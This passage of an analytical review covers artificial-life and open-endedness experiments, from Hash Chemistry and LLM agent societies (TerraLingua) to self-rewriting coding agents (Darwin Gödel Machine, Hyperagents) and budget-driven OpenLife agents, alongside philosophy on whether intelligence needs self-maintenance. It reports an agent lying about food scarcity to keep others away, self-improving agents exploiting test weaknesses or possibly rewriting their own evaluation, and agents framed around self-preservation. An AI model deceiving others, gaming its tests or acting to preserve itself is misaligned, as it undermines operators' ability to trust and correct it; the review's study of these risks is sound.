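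One set of experiments made the outcome of some contests between clusters depend on the hash of the two clusters combined, so a cluster could beat one rival and lose to another, as in rock-paper-scissors. The number of different patterns that reproduced was highest when about 40% of contests used this rule. When all contests used it, patterns stayed small.

The other experiments varied the grid size and ran for 20,000 steps. On grids up to 300 cells wide, clusters stayed at an average of two or three cells, but the number of different patterns kept rising. On grids about 300 cells wide or wider, some runs suddenly produced giant clusters. At a width of 320, five of the ten runs did this, and the largest clusters contained tens of thousands of cells.

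The giants won because of their size, not their scores. Each contest begins by picking cells, so a cluster with a tenth of the occupied cells takes part in about 19% of contests and has more chances to be copied than a smaller one. In the runaway conditions, average scores tended to fall as average size rose. Small grids had prevented giants from taking over only because their edges cut off part of any copy that didn't fit. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges so that nothing was cut off, giants took over in 29 of 30 runs, at every size they tried.

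Growth from two cells to tens of thousands is weak evidence of novelty by the complexity definition, because it comes from how the program picks contestants. Horiguchi and Sayama themselves call size a deliberately simple measure. The steady supply of new small patterns is not much better evidence. With 1,000 cell types there are 4 million patterns of two touching cells, so mutation could go on supplying new ones throughout a run. A shadow run, with winners chosen at random, would show how much selection adds.

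The arbitrary score is a deeper problem because, with a good hash function, a cluster's score doesn't help predict the score of a slightly different cluster. Evolution therefore can't improve a design bit by bit, as it improved the eye. An observer could learn that large clusters spread, but studying past winners would hardly help them tell which pattern will score well next. Hash Chemistry shows that a program can provide a practically inexhaustible supply of individuals. Whether any of them is interesting depends on the world they live in, which here contains little except competition for space.

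For deployed software, the giant clusters are more instructive than the supply of patterns. The designers' score still decided every contest between two different clusters, but it no longer predicted what would take over. Something similar could happen wherever competing programs get more chances to spread by occupying more of a shared resource. An operator would have to monitor each program's share of the resource as well as its score.

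### TerraLingua

Language models can supply a richer world, because a text can contain a map, a promise or a law. In *TerraLingua* (2026), copies of the same 32-billion-parameter language model each control one agent on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. A run starts with 20 agents and lasts up to 3,000 steps. Agents lose energy at every step, eat to regain it, and die when it runs out or after 100 steps. They can talk, give or steal energy, and produce offspring with slightly altered personality traits.

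The agents can also write texts, called artifacts in the paper, which stay on the grid after the agents that wrote them die. Other agents can read, edit, carry or destroy these texts. The researchers set no task, and in the standard condition the agents' instructions contain only minimal encouragement to understand their surroundings.

After each run, other language models analyse the records without affecting the agents. They rate each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with everything written earlier in that run, and identify which earlier texts it drew on. Separate formulas measure the complexity of the writing. The table gives averages over five runs for four of the eight conditions.

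| Condition | Steps survived | Artifacts per agent | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.68 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 | 0.73 |
| Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 | Not compared here |
| Agents can't see existing artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.60 |

Agents told to be creative wrote a great deal and neglected to eat or reproduce. Agents in the standard condition built most persistently on earlier texts, and the longest line of descent averaged 175 texts. One group went from notes about first meetings to a protocol for sharing energy and then a master plan. Late in another run, an agent wrote an order for all beings to report to a certain cell. Agents responded with manifestos for freedom, and a later text included a threat against anyone who collaborated without permission.

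Most artifacts had a novelty score of zero. In the standard condition, only about one in 250 scored above 3. The paper argues that novelty should count only alongside persistence, long lines of descent and rising complexity, and concludes that TerraLingua supports open-ended cultural evolution.

This conclusion is too strong, because the observer compares each text only with others from the same run. The opening message "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because nothing had come before it. Notice boards, manifestos and farewell notes were new to the grid, but the agents' model had presumably been trained on thousands of them. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed data can't be open-ended for an observer who can model that data, though they allow that the changing text it receives as input might overcome this limit. TerraLingua depends on that possibility, and a fair test would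 check whether its agents write anything that would surprise an observer familiar with the training data. Its observer was another language model trained on similar data, but it was not asked to judge this.

The condition in which agents couldn't see artifacts is a useful control. Its lines of descent were short, but this shows little because agents can't build on texts they can't read. However, its agents also wrote less complex texts and cooperated less, although they used the same model. Shared texts therefore changed the population's behavior, even if the ideas in them came from human writing.

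The main lesson for deployed agents is that testing a single agent before release would not reveal habits that build up over generations. The model never changed during a run, so any such habit had to be in the texts or in inherited traits. An operator would need to inspect the documents that agents leave for one another, some of which may be false. One agent wrote a warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its recorded reasoning that it hoped to keep others away and leave itself a clear path. Such deception was rare, and the paper attributes the agents' general helpfulness partly to their training.

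### Programs that rewrite themselves

Waddington's demand has a fairly literal answer in software that edits its own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. In practice, such proofs are almost never available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run code, and repeats four steps:

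1. Choose a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent study its own test results and propose an improvement.
3. Have it write this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming problems, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a standard set of real programming tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, another set, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model never changed, but the agents had written better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts and pick the best. The improvements carried over to a newer language model that the system hadn't used during its evolution. With that model, the first agent solved 19%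 of a sample of 200 SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

The archive mattered because two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents. A version that kept only the latest agent improved less, as did one in which the original agent made all the changes.

Several researchers have since changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution with a measure based on an agent's whole family tree. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that this measure combines the performance of all the agent's descendants. An agent that performs badly can therefore still rank highly if its descendants perform well.

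*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what an agent should improve. That procedure suits coding but little else. A hyperagent can rewrite the procedure too. Some hyperagents evolved on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot. These hyperagents added a memory of past attempts and a record of which changes had helped.

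The researchers then froze these evolved procedures and used them on a new task, marking answers to difficult mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best marking agents scored 0.63, while the original procedure still produced agents that scored 0. Some of this gain probably came from fixing the format of the answers, which was the only reason the first marking agent scored 0. In longer runs where the procedure could keep changing, agents scored 0.64 with a head start from the earlier tasks and 0.61 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

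Both systems produced methods that their designers hadn't specified, but neither has been shown to do so indefinitely. People chose the tasks, so the systems had the fixed standard of success that Taylor described, and an agent that solved every task could not raise its score any further. Zhang and colleagues say that their hyperagent results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, and they suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents.

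A fixed test makes the goal of deployed software predictable, but not the methods the software will use to reach it. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports no harmful behaviour, but warns that if a test leaves out safety, the self-improvement loop could amplify unsafe behaviour over successive generations. The hyperagents couldn't see the final test questions, so they couldn't copy the answers, but they could still exploit weaknesses in the tests they trained on. An operator can still review each change and reject it, unless the software produces changes faster than people can check them. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues have also let hyperagents try to improve the rule that chooses parents. If software could rewrite its own evaluation as well, a rising score would no longer show that it was getting better at what its operators wanted.

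## Whether intelligence depends on self-maintenance

The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine became better programmers without doing anything to keep themselves running. Some philosophers and biologists would say that the agents were therefore not intelligent, however good their code was. Their view rests on the idea that mind is continuous with life, which has a modest and a radical version.

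### Weak and strong continuity

The weak version of the claim that intelligence depends on self-maintenance holds that intelligence evolved in living things and serves their needs. The strong version holds that only systems that maintain themselves can be intelligent, because nothing matters to any other system. *Examining the Continuity between Life and Mind* (Wiese and Friston, 2021) uses the labels differently. Its weak thesis is that every living system has a basic mind, and its strong thesis is that the concepts that explain basic minds are also central to explaining minds that represent the world. Neither of the paper's theses by itself rules out an intelligent machine.

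The weak version of the claim, that intelligence evolved in living things and serves their needs, is easy to accept and implies little about machines. Flight evolved that way too, but aeroplanes can fly without being alive.

In their work on autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela went much further. They wrote that "living as a process is a process of cognition", so that even a bacterium is a cognitive system. Their followers often take this to mean that being autopoietic, being alive and being cognitive are the same thing. Wheeler quotes a more careful version from the philosopher Evan Thompson. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson holds that life and mind share basic principles of organisation, and that a mind's organisation is "an enriched version" of a living thing's.

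Anyone who thinks that organisation can be copied into other materials could accept Thompson's statement and still expect to build a mind. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that this may be harder than it sounds, and that even a functionalist, who cares only about what the parts of a system do, can doubt that minds could run on computers. People usually assume that this doubt requires caring about the hardware itself. Two devices can both add numbers and differ in everything else they do. If thinking depends on the detailed activity of living cells, and not just on the broad pattern of signals between them, a computer that reproduced only the broad pattern would lack some of the relevant functions.

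### The argument for the strong version

Most of the premises for the strong version come from Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, who were asking what robots with sensors and motors still lacked. Applied to intelligence, the argument goes like this:

1. A system is intelligent only if things matter to it.
2. Things matter to a system only if it has goals of its own.
3. A system has goals of its own only if its existence depends on what it does.
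4. Computers and present-day robots exist whether or not they do anything.
5. So they are not intelligent.

Froese and Ziemke write mostly about cognition and meaning. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) applies similar reasoning directly to AI and argues that without agency there is "no true general intelligence".

The idea that a system can be intelligent only if things matter to it draws on the frame problem, the problem of how to pick out the few relevant facts in a situation without first checking all the irrelevant ones. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people manage this because they respond to what is significant for them. A person who smells smoke in a hotel doesn't have to work out that the colour of the carpet is irrelevant. Dreyfus concluded that a machine for which nothing was significant would never learn to act intelligently in our world.

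An engineer might try to make things matter to a machine by giving it signals that stand for needs. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two extra inputs, standing for hunger and thirst. These inputs changed what the robot did, but only an observer would interpret one of them as thirst, so Froese and Ziemke consider it at best a metaphor to say that the robot wanted a drink. *Glamour muscles* (2023) makes a similar point about phones. A programmer can make a phone give increasingly urgent warnings as its battery runs down, but the phone does not care whether anyone charges it.

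Froese and Ziemke draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas to explain where an organism's own goals come from. A target-seeking torpedo senses and steers much as an animal does, but it exists whether or not it is running, while an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Events can therefore be good or bad for the organism itself. *Glamour muscles* adds that the risk of falling apart isn't enough for this, since soufflés and whirlpools can fall apart too.

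Froese and Ziemke also reject a less demanding criterion, proposed by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that keep it within some limit. Bourgine and Stewart imagined a robot that moves about on a table without stopping or falling off the edge. Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, even though crossing made no difference to it. This is a good argument against arbitrary limits, but the edge of the table is not arbitrary in the same way, because a robot that falls off may break.

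One of the argument's two weak points is the link between self-maintenance and meaning. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that this link doesn't follow by logical necessity, and ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the resulting theory. *Living systems* shares their starting point but rejects the link, arguing that the two-way relationship between an organism and its environment does not justify talk of purposes. Others want to keep the link but loosen it. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) examines a proposal to base an artificial agent's norms on patterns of sensing and moving that sustain themselves, as habits do, instead of on metabolism.

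The other weak point is the step from meaning to intelligence. Froese and Ziemke adapt five steps from Thompson:

- Life is self-production plus adaptivity.
- Self-production gives a system an identity.
- An adaptive identity gives it a world.
- Identity and world together amount to "sense-making".
- Sense-making is cognition.

The first four claims describe what organisms have. Only the last excludes machines from cognition, and it equates two things without showing that they are the same. Someone who thinks proving a theorem is also a form of cognition has been given no reason to accept that last claim.

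### Machines that solve open problems

Theorems are now the hardest case for the strong version. Agüera y Arcas (2025), a Google researcher who worked on the "Computational Life" experiments, admitted that no AI had yet extended human knowledge on its own. In a December 2025 interview, he suggested testing AI only on unsolved mathematical problems, because their solutions couldn't be in the training data (Crockett, 2025). He thought this was too much to require of anything intelligent, since most people would fail, but that an AI that passed would be much harder to dismiss.

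AI models have since solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Claude Opus 5.5 also proved the theorems in Doubrovinski's paper on individuality. Yet these models do nothing to keep themselves in existence. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and the file stays the same whether or not the model finds a proof. It can sit unused for a year and work just as well afterwards. People pay for the electricity and replace broken chips.

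Companies tend to keep successful models in service and retire the others, so a model's performance affects how long people go on running it. This doesn't show that the model maintains itself, because people also keep using a popular design of hammer.

Defenders of the strong version could say that the model has skill but no purposes of its own, since it does not care whether the conjecture is true and would work just as hard on a pointless exercise. That may well be right, but it concedes that the model has the skill, and so that it is intelligent in the ordinary sense of the word. If defenders use "intelligence" to mean something more, no feat of problem-solving could count against their thesis, and it no longer predicts what machines will be unable to do. Dreyfus did predict that machines without a body and needs like ours would be unable to find what is relevant, but a program has to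 do that constantly to solve an open problem.

Another reply is that the models borrow from human purposes. People with needs and interests wrote the training text, invented the notation and decided which problems were worth solving. This is historically correct, and it supports a version of the thesis that I think is worth keeping, that there may be no intelligence without living things somewhere in its past. But having borrowed something doesn't mean lacking it, since human mathematicians also learn their methods from other people and usually work on problems that somebody else posed.

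The best reply is that the strong version of the thesis is true of autonomy but not of intelligence. A proof's validity does not depend on whether its author has anything at stake, so there is no obvious reason why finding the proof should. Whether a goal is a system's own, however, does seem to depend on what the system needs. The argument then loses its first premise, and its conclusion becomes that present machines have no goals of their own.

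Froese and Ziemke were trying to improve scientific models of natural cognition, and they say that this limitation might not matter to an engineer. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which criticises computational theories of mind, separates ability from life in a similar way. It accepts that a sophisticated AI system might genuinely anticipate events, but denies that this would make it alive or a candidate for consciousness, because outsiders would still have to build and maintain the part that does the predicting. That leaves open whether consciousness requires metabolism, which is a different question from whether intelligence does.

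Self-maintenance can also occur without much intelligence. Agüera y Arcas's *Is Life a Form of Computation?* describes how, in 2020, his colleague Alex Mordvintsev replaced the fixed rule of a cellular automaton with a small neural network in every cell. Mordvintsev trained the cells to grow into a picture of a lizard, which could regrow its tail, limbs and head. The lizard repairs itself within its grid better than any language model does, but it can't do anything else.

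### Life and intelligence as computation

Agüera y Arcas accepts that life and intelligence are closely related, but draws the opposite conclusion about machines. He told Crockett that life is a "self-modifying computational state of matter" that can grow, heal and pass on its traits when it replicates. His argument, which he develops in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) and several shorter pieces, has roughly these steps:

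1. To reproduce, a system needs stored instructions and a machine that reads them and builds what they describe.
2. Such a machine is a universal computer, so life is computational.
3. The same computation can run on any suitable material.
4. Living things have to predict their surroundings and one another, so evolution selects for intelligence along with life.
5. Intelligence is therefore computational too, and doesn't require biology.

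The first two steps rely on von Neumann. In *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025), Agüera y Arcas says von Neumann proved that "in order to replicate, you need to be a computer". This overstates the result. Von Neumann showed that a tape and a general-purpose builder are enough for a machine to reproduce, not that they are necessary. Langton's loop copies itself without being a universal computer, and in Agüera y Arcas's own BFF experiments, an emulator read the replicators' instructions for them. His claim is more plausible for modern cells, whose ribosomes do follow stored instructions, though he acknowledges that cells differ greatly from ordinary computers. A human body has about 300 quintillion ribosomes working in parallel, and random collisions between molecules disturb every step.

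Agüera y Arcas uses the example of an artificial kidney made of carbon nanotubes to argue that material doesn't matter. In the book's introduction, which Antikythera has put online, he says that a patient wouldn't care what the kidney was made of as long as it worked. But it works only if it filters blood, so Sober's reply to Langton applies here too. The example supports the claim that a kidney can be made of other materials, but not that a computation alone can be a kidney.

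This objection is weaker against intelligence than against life. A proof or prediction produced by a chip is a real one, just as a simulated game of chess is a real game. For this reason, I think step 5 is more secure than the argument leading up to it. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika also defend step 5 independently in *AI Is Evolving*, based on what AI models can already do.

His definitions don't all fit this conclusion. In the interview with Crockett, he says that intelligence is about modelling and predicting the world, oneself and others in order to get on better and "persist through time". He infers that any living system is intelligent. But if persistence is part of the definition, a language model hardly qualifies, because its predictions do nothing to help it persist. In the book's introduction, he avoids the problem by treating prediction and intelligence as equivalent. He needs this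 second definition to count today's AI models as intelligent, but it removes much of the close connection between intelligence and life.

In his 2025 essay, Agüera y Arcas addresses the objection from biology. He grants that a cochlear implant, an electronic device that replaces part of the ear, may not be alive, since it can't grow, heal or reproduce, but he calls it "purposive" because it has a purpose. He adds that there are more cochlear implants every year, and that a kidney can't reproduce by itself either. Both depend on a larger system, so he counts people and their technology together as one living whole, which would include AI.

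This brings Agüera y Arcas closer to his opponents than their disagreement over computation suggests. A kidney's purpose comes from the body it serves, and by the same reasoning an AI model's purpose comes from the people and machines around it. Froese and Ziemke would largely agree, but conclude that the purpose isn't the model's own. They mainly disagree with him about whether a system needs its own purposes to be intelligent, and here the problems that AI models have solved support his view.

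### OpenLife

The language models that solve open problems do not have to do anything to stay running. Masumori and colleagues tried to change that in their OpenLife project by giving agents a budget. Every call to a language model cost money, and an agent whose budget ran out counted as dead. The agents could use the internet, post on social media, write software and receive payments, whereas those in TerraLingua lived on a simulated grid.

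Six agents had been running for about twelve weeks by mid-June 2026, and the experiment was still going. Two used Anthropic's Claude, two used Google's Gemini, one used OpenAI's GPT and one used Gemma, an open model that ran locally. Nobody gave them a task. A seventh agent, which was not trying to survive, changed the software under human supervision.

A language model retains nothing between sessions, so the software starts each agent on a timer and gives it files to read, including one about who it is and another about how to act. The agent can edit these files, which influences its next session. Its longer-term memory is a network of short statements. The language model judges from their meaning whether two statements are related and how strongly, so it can link a submission to its later rejection even if the two share no words. After ten weeks, the main part of the first agent's network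 had 2,690 items and 10,210 links, and one of its clusters was about failed attempts to make money.

The researchers tested this memory on 12 questions and had another language model mark the answers. It scored 2.53 out of 3 for relevance and used 721 tokens per question. A method that gave the model an index of the entire memory scored 2.36 and covered more material, but used 20,226 tokens per question. With so few questions, the difference in token use is more convincing than the difference in quality.

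Early on, the timer woke the first agent every five minutes, and on some nights the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description as a message to "the next self who wakes up". Later, when their mass posting drew little response, the agents began writing for platforms that suited them better. One agent received an access key in an unsolicited email and used the key before checking who had sent it. The agents then began to record how much they trusted each contact.

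The researchers sorted about 10,500 chat messages into reactions and spontaneous messages. A message counted as a reaction if a person or another agent had written something in the previous 15 minutes. At first almost all messages were reactions, but from late April spontaneous ones rose steeply and came to outnumber them. By then the researchers had removed defaults that discouraged self-preservation, and they say they can't separate the agents' own development from the effect of such changes.

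Under the 15-minute rule, more messages count as spontaneous in a quieter chat, even if the agents behave exactly as before. The paper doesn't discuss this effect. If other participants' messages arrive at random, on average one every five minutes, the chance of a gap of at least 15 minutes before any given moment is e⁻³, or about 5%. If they arrive every 30 minutes on average, it is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. This can't explain why activity rose in April, but it may help to explain why the spontaneous share stayed high in May, when the total number of messages fell.

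The agents started with a fixed balance of $600. None earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. Around day 79, sami collected its essays into a short book and put it on sale, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first money any of the agents had earned outside tasks set by the researchers, and it equalled a third of one day's allowance.

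Masumori and colleagues blame the low earnings partly on the agents and partly on the internet, where sign-up checks and phone verification are designed for human users. They also report that language models that competently solve the problems they are given are much weaker at finding and solving the problems they must solve to keep themselves going. This is useful evidence against tying intelligence to self-maintenance, because the agents were bad at supporting themselves even though their models were good at solving problems.

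### What the confounds leave standing

The OpenLife paper calls the project a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. People created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and carried out changes that the agents requested. The researchers also added new processes, sensors and tools throughout the run. The agents could also find out that they were part of an artificial life project, and they sometimes discussed this. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what artificial creatures are supposed to say when they fear for their existence, so an agent that knew about the project might have written sami's message to its next self whether or not money was short.

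Masumori and colleagues defend the repairs and redesigns as part of their method, because a system that can't change can't show how it would build itself a place in the world. This is reasonable for learning what such agents need, but it doesn't establish whether the budget caused the behaviour. To test that, the researchers could run matching agents with the same instructions and visible balance, but tell half of them that nothing happens when the balance reaches zero.

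The paper reports that no agents have so far tried to seize resources or escape containment. It adds that this does not guarantee safety, because people control the agents' resources and can stop any of them.

### Whether a budget gives an agent its own norms

Masumori and colleagues say that the budget makes persistence "normative", meaning that events can be good or bad for the agent. They don't claim that OpenLife is alive or fully autonomous. Its results are mixed on the three conditions for agency that they cite: individuality, asymmetry and normativity.

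The agents have some individuality. Each one rewrites the files that shape its next session, and the topics of their self-directed writing grew more distinct from early April to mid-May, but they remained hard to tell apart in conversation. More importantly, an agent's activity does not determine its boundaries. The researchers decided which files, accounts and money belonged to sami, and if someone copied the files, there would be two samis.

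The agents do better on asymmetry. They start conversations, publish work that nobody requested and can now change how often they wake up, although a timer still wakes them. One agent has composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

Normativity depends on the budget, which resembles the rule about staying on the left half of the table. The researchers decided that a balance of zero would count as death, though they could have chosen another figure. When the agents couldn't earn enough, the researchers changed the rule and paid them an allowance. An agent that saves money is regulating its behaviour by a standard it can fail to meet, but the researchers set that standard.

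The comparison with the table isn't perfect, because the costs are real. Somebody has to pay for every call to a language model. If the agents paid their own bills, a provider would cut them off when they ran out of money, however the researchers defined death. People also depend on money, and nobody thinks this makes their need for food less their own. But a person without money goes hungry because of how the body works, and the rules about wages and prices only determine how hard it is to get food. Hinrichs and colleagues hold that an environment can be meaningful to a system only if the system has a similar physical need.

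An OpenLife agent needs money to keep running, but it doesn't have to maintain itself to stay intact. If a bacterium goes without food for long enough, its membrane fails and its contents leak out. An agent's files don't change when its money runs out, so anyone with access to them and another $15 can restart it the next day.
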